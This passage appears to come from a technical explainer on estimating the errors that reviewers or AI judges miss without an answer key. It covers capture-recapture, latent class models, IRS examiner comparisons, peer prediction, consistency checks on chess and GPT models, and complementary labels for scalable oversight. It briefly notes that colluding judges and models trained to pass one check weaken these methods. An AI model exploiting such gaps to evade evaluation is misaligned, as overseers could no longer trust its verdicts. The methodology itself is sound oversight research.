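In the illustrative case, suppose two judges examine the 875 approvals. One finds 12 misses and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 misses. Together the judges have found 16 different misses, so about 4 remain unfound. With numbers this small, a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 17 to 31.

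The formula also assumes that every reported flaw is real. If each judge wrongly rejects 2% of the 855 sound approvals, each count rises by about 17, but the overlap hardly changes because the judges rarely make the same random mistake. The formula then gives 29 × 27 / 6, or about 130 misses. The judges should therefore check each other's objections before anyone counts the overlap.

Software engineers have used the method since the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting defects in a program and seeing what share of them testers found. A year later, Basin replaced the planted defects with those found by a second tester. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections, in which several people read a design document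 separately. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but if they had all overlooked the same defects, an estimate that was too low might also have seemed plausible to them.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared six versions of the estimate with the true number of defects.

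The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four readers, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no wild overestimates. With three readers, even the version they recommended was typically 27% too low, and another version once gave an estimate 15 times the true number. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and attributed them to assumptions that software inspection does not fully meet.

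The formula fails entirely when two judges find nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper on building software with AI, describes a review that found 12 defects, none of which the AI model Claude had detected while building the software. The paper uses a corrected formula that adds one to each count:

(0 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 12.

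The calculation returns the second judge's count whenever the first judge finds nothing, so it would have given 12 even if another hundred defects had remained. The result therefore doesn't show that no defects remain.

### Flaws that no judge can see

Suppose that 100 items are flawed and that 40 of the flaws are invisible to everyone available. Each of two judges finds 80% of the other 60, so they find 48 each and have about 38 in common. The formula gives

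48 × 48 / 38.4 = 60.

The judges have found about 58 flaws between them, so the evaluator would conclude that only 2 remain, when the true number is 42. The judges' reports would be the same if the 40 invisible flaws did not exist, so no statistical method can tell from these reports whether they do. The evaluator therefore can't use the judges' agreement to determine whether they share a blind spot.

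The estimate can be too low even when every flaw is detectable. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of detection by each judge, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each judge finds 50 flaws, and 41 of these are the same because both judges find most of the easy ones, so the formula gives 61. If the judges specialise, the estimate can be too high. Suppose instead that half of the flaws are security flaws and half are timing flaws. If one judge finds 90% of the security flaws and 10% of the timing flaws, and the other does the reverse, each still finds 50 flaws but only 9 are the same, so the formula gives 278.

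The version that Briand and colleagues recommended, called the *jackknife estimator*, allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. It uses the number of flaws that only one judge found as a sign of how many nobody found. For *k* judges, its simplest form is

*N* ≈ flaws found + (*k* − 1)/*k* × flaws that only one judge found.

With the easy and hard flaws above, this gives an estimate of 68 for two judges and 78 for four. Adding judges brings the estimate closer to 100 because each has some chance of finding the hard flaws. In the example with 40 invisible flaws, the estimate from four judges would still be about 61.

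AI judges are cheap enough that an evaluator could use four or more. But the comparisons of medical models suggested that copies of one model, or models with similar training, may overlook the same flaws. Adding a person or a different kind of tool may therefore reveal more than adding another copy.

### Estimating the judges' error rates as well

Correcting for a panel's mistakes requires the panel's error rates. *Latent class models* estimate those rates together with the share of items that are flawed, treating each item's true status as unobserved, or latent. Hui and Walter introduced the approach for medical tests, and veterinary researchers often use it when no perfect test for a disease exists.

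*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the three assumptions. The share of flawed items (in medicine, the prevalence of the disease) has to differ between the groups of items. Each judge has to have the same error rates in every group. The judges' mistakes have to be *conditionally independent*. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this as meaning that once you know an animal's true status, knowing one test's result doesn't help you predict the other's.

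Suppose two judges each detect 80% of flawed items and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. They judge two batches of 1,000 items each, one with 100 flawed items and the other with 400. The evaluator sees only these counts.

| Illustrative counts | Both reject | Only the first rejects | Only the second rejects | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch with 100 flawed items | 73 | 97 | 97 | 733 |
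| Batch with 400 flawed items | 262 | 118 | 118 | 502 |

For each batch, if *q* is the flawed share, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the judges' detection rates, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their false-alarm rates, then

share that both reject = *q* *d*₁ *d*₂ + (1 − *q*) *f*₁ *f*₂.

Similar equations describe the other columns. The four counts in a batch add up to 1,000, so only three of each batch's equations are independent. Two batches give six equations, enough to solve for the six unknowns: two error rates for each judge and a flawed share for each batch. Solving them recovers the original figures. But the same counts also fit judges who detect only 10% of flaws and reject 80% of sound items, in batches that are 90% and 60% flawed. To rule out this second solution, the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

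If the two batches had the same flawed share, the second would add no information. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* attributes to Hui and Walter the condition that the number of batches must be at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1), where *R* is the number of judges. With three judges, one batch is therefore enough.

The model's estimates can still be wrong if the judges share a blind spot. Suppose that 40% of the flawed items in each batch look sound to both judges, who reject them only as often as they reject sound items. The model will fit the resulting counts perfectly but estimate the flawed shares at 6% and 24%, when the true shares are 10% and 40%. It will also estimate each judge's detection rate at 80%, when the true rate is 52%. Adding judges with the same blind spot would not reveal the error, because the model cannot distinguish these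 flawed items from sound ones.

Other kinds of dependence are easier to anticipate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests often work in similar ways, or all do better when a disease is severe, and that ignoring this dependence can bias the estimates. Researchers can add terms to the model for correlation between two tests' errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process. An evaluator might do the same for two AI judges from the same developer.

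The extra terms are also unknowns, so the evaluator needs more judges, more batches or outside knowledge to estimate them. The evaluator also has to choose which terms to include, and *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the results always depend to some extent on the model chosen. If several reasonable models give different estimates of the flawed share, the evaluator should report the range.

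### Learning from differences between examiners

Capture–recapture and latent class models need several judges to examine the same items. *Detection-controlled estimation* can use items that only one judge examined, by comparing how much different judges find in similar work. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applied it to audits by the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

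Feinstein used two equations. One described how much income a taxpayer hides, given characteristics such as income and occupation. The other described what fraction of the hidden income an examiner finds, given the complexity of the return and the examiner's grade. Feinstein also estimated individual detection rates for the 43 examiners in each year's data who had audited at least 15 returns. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers and one consistently finds twice as much, the other is probably missing at least half.

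On average, the examiners detected about 50% of the evasion. Feinstein estimated that each dollar detected corresponded to $1.94 of total evasion for 1982, with a 90% interval of roughly $1.60 to $2.40, and $1.96 for 1985. Using these figures, he estimated total unpaid tax for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the IRS's estimate of $84.9 billion. The IRS had based most of its adjustments on a 1976 study in which examiners re-examined returns using additional income records, so its method resembled re-adjudication by better-informed judges.

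The two estimates are reassuringly close, but comparing examiners measures their relative detection rates better than their absolute ones. Suppose three reviewers each judge 1,000 randomly assigned approvals and find 18, 12 and 6 flaws.

| Illustrative figures | Flaws per 1,000 approvals | Best reviewer detects | Second detects | Third detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the best reviewer is nearly perfect | 20 | 90% | 60% | 30% |
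| If the best reviewer misses most flaws | 40 | 45% | 30% | 15% |

Both rows fit the three counts equally well. In Feinstein's model, the absolute level comes from the mathematical forms he assumed for evasion and detection. These forms in effect set a detection rate for the best examiners, which ranged from about 75% to over 90% depending on the version of the model.

Examiners are generally thought to catch false deductions more easily than hidden income, because deductions leave a paper trail, but the model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for deductions. Feinstein called these results "somewhat troubling". When he estimated hidden income separately and assumed that examiners caught every false deduction, the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77. He suggested calibrating the model with cases judged by a group of outstanding examiners, but that requires knowing which examiners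 are outstanding.

The IRS later adopted the method. *Tax Gap*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the result was too high or too low. It could be too low because it leaves out any evasion that all examiners miss, or too high if some examiners report evasion that did not occur.

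An IRS pilot suggests that regular examiners tend to miss the same problems. Specialists in the finances of very wealthy people reviewed a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different potential problems than regular examiners did. If regular examiners usually overlook these problems, the estimate of undetected evasion omits them too. According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group.

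*Peer prediction* may help identify the best-informed judge without an answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) gives the example of a circle of radius 1 rolling once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say it turns three times, but the correct answer is four. Someone who knows this can predict the common mistake, while people who make the mistake are unlikely to predict that someone else will answer four. The judge who best predicts the others' answers is therefore probably the best informed.

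This method works only if the judges answer honestly and share the same background assumptions, and Qiu and colleagues have no firm solution for judges who collude. The method also only ranks the judges. The same question appeared in a 1982 American college entrance exam, and its setter got the answer wrong. In a group where everyone wrongly answered three, everyone would still predict the others perfectly.

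### Contradictory answers

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a judge has made an error without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses such contradictions to test models on questions whose answers people can't judge.

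The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move, but its estimate of the player's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move was made.

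Fluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions about future events. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table shows how often strong contradictions occurred, including when the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
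|---|---|---|---|
| An event's chances of happening and not happening add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Totals and sports records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with the rule it targeted but not with the others. Performance on Bayes' rule appeared to get worse, but only by about five of 51 sets of questions, which may be chance. Even so, a model trained to pass one check may fail others, and passing that check is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it would have been before the training.

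To use this method on a reviewer, an evaluator could submit two versions of each plan that differ only in wording. Suppose the reviewer judges 200 such pairs and approves one version and rejects the other in 12 of them. Each of those 12 pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, since the two plans are either both flawed or both sound. So the reviewer has made at least 12 errors in 400 verdicts, but the evaluator doesn't know how many were misses and how many were wrongful rejections. The evaluator must also check that the rewording didn't add or remove a flaw.

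Consistent answers prove much less, because a reviewer who approved everything would never contradict itself and would miss every flaw. Good reviewers may also contradict themselves so rarely that random checks find nothing. Fluri and colleagues used a search designed to find contradictions in Leela's ratings and found up to nine times as many as with random sampling. An evaluator who wants to find errors should use such a search, but can't treat its results as an error rate for ordinary items.

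### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no judge can solve a problem, but several can each rule out some of the possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

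The method applies to questions with *K* possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator has a *complementary label*, an answer known to be wrong.

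A correct answer from the AI system never matches a complementary label. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the label is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong answers. The share of matches is therefore the system's error rate divided by *K* − 1. If *q* is the share of complementary labels that the system's answers avoid, then

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)(1 − *q*) = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

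Suppose specialists supply 300 complementary labels for questions with four possible answers, and the AI system chose the excluded answer in 15 cases, or 5%. Its estimated error rate is three times that, or 15%, which puts its estimated accuracy at 85%. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average, but its 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 if the correct answers to all 300 questions were known.

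The evaluator needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many complementary labels as fully known answers to get the same precision, where *A* is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for a system that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 possible answers.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing question sets, generating the specialists' replies from the known answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, a model's accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Estimates from three samples of 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining the ordinary labels with a larger number of complementary ones gave an average of 78.0% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. These tests support the arithmetic, but they don't show how reliably real specialists can rule answers out.

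The specialists' mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose all the approved items in the illustrative case are diagnoses with four possible answers, and 2.3% are wrong. If specialists wrongly rule out their own field in 2% of the cases that belong to it, the estimated flawed share will be about 4.2%. Each mistaken exclusion of a correct diagnosis looks like an error by the reviewer, and the formula multiplies it by three.

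The method also assumes that exactly one listed answer is correct, that the specialists' fields don't overlap and that the evaluator chooses specialists at random. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, where each engineer could say whether a fault is in their own component. It is less suited to judging a whole plan, which may fail because of how its parts interact.

### Proof checkers and tests

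Proof checkers and executable tests can check work that no person could have produced, but they check less than an expert does. For instance, a proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

An evaluator can use this to divide the work between the checker and people. Suppose the illustrative items are formal proofs and the reviewer read them without running a checker. Of the 20 misses, 12 contain an invalid step and 8 prove the wrong statement. The checker finds all 12 invalid proofs, so the evaluator knows there are at least 12 misses. People then only have to judge whether the formal statements match the intended claims, and a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. If the planner wrote its proofs in ordinary language, a rejection by the checker is weaker evidence, because whoever translated the proof into formal language may have introduced the error.

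As the coding experiments showed, passing a test is usually weaker evidence about a program than failing one, because a test covers only the inputs it tries. But if the evaluator draws those inputs at random from real use, the rule of three applies. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than 0.1% of such inputs.

This upper limit covers only failures that the test can detect. A crash is obvious, but detecting a wrong result usually requires knowing the right one. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this requirement by checking a relation between results, such as whether a route planner finds the same shortest distance when someone swaps the start and end of a journey on two-way roads. Fluri and colleagues describe their consistency checks as a form of metamorphic testing. Like those checks, metamorphic testing in general can't detect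 errors that preserve the relation.

The methods in this section put limits on different quantities, and several can be wrong in either direction.

| Method | What it estimates or limits | From which side | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | Number of flaws that the judges can see | Usually from below | Shared blind spots and hard flaws make it too low; false alarms and specialised judges make it too high |
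| Latent class models | Flawed share and the judges' error rates | Neither side guaranteed | Mistakes that coincide, or error rates that differ between batches |
| Detection-controlled estimation | What the best judge would have found | From below if the best judge's assumed detection rate is too high | Flaws that every judge misses; false alarms can make it too high |
| Consistency checks | Number of wrong answers | From below | Errors that do not contradict each other |
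| Complementary labels | Accuracy on questions with a fixed list of answers | Neither side; right on average | Mistaken exclusions, overlapping fields or a correct answer missing from the list |
| Proof checkers | Number of flawed proofs | From below | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Failed tests | Number of flawed programs | From below | A faulty test, or a flaw that no test triggers |
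| Passed tests on random real inputs | How often one program fails | From above | Failures that the test can't recognise, or new conditions of use |
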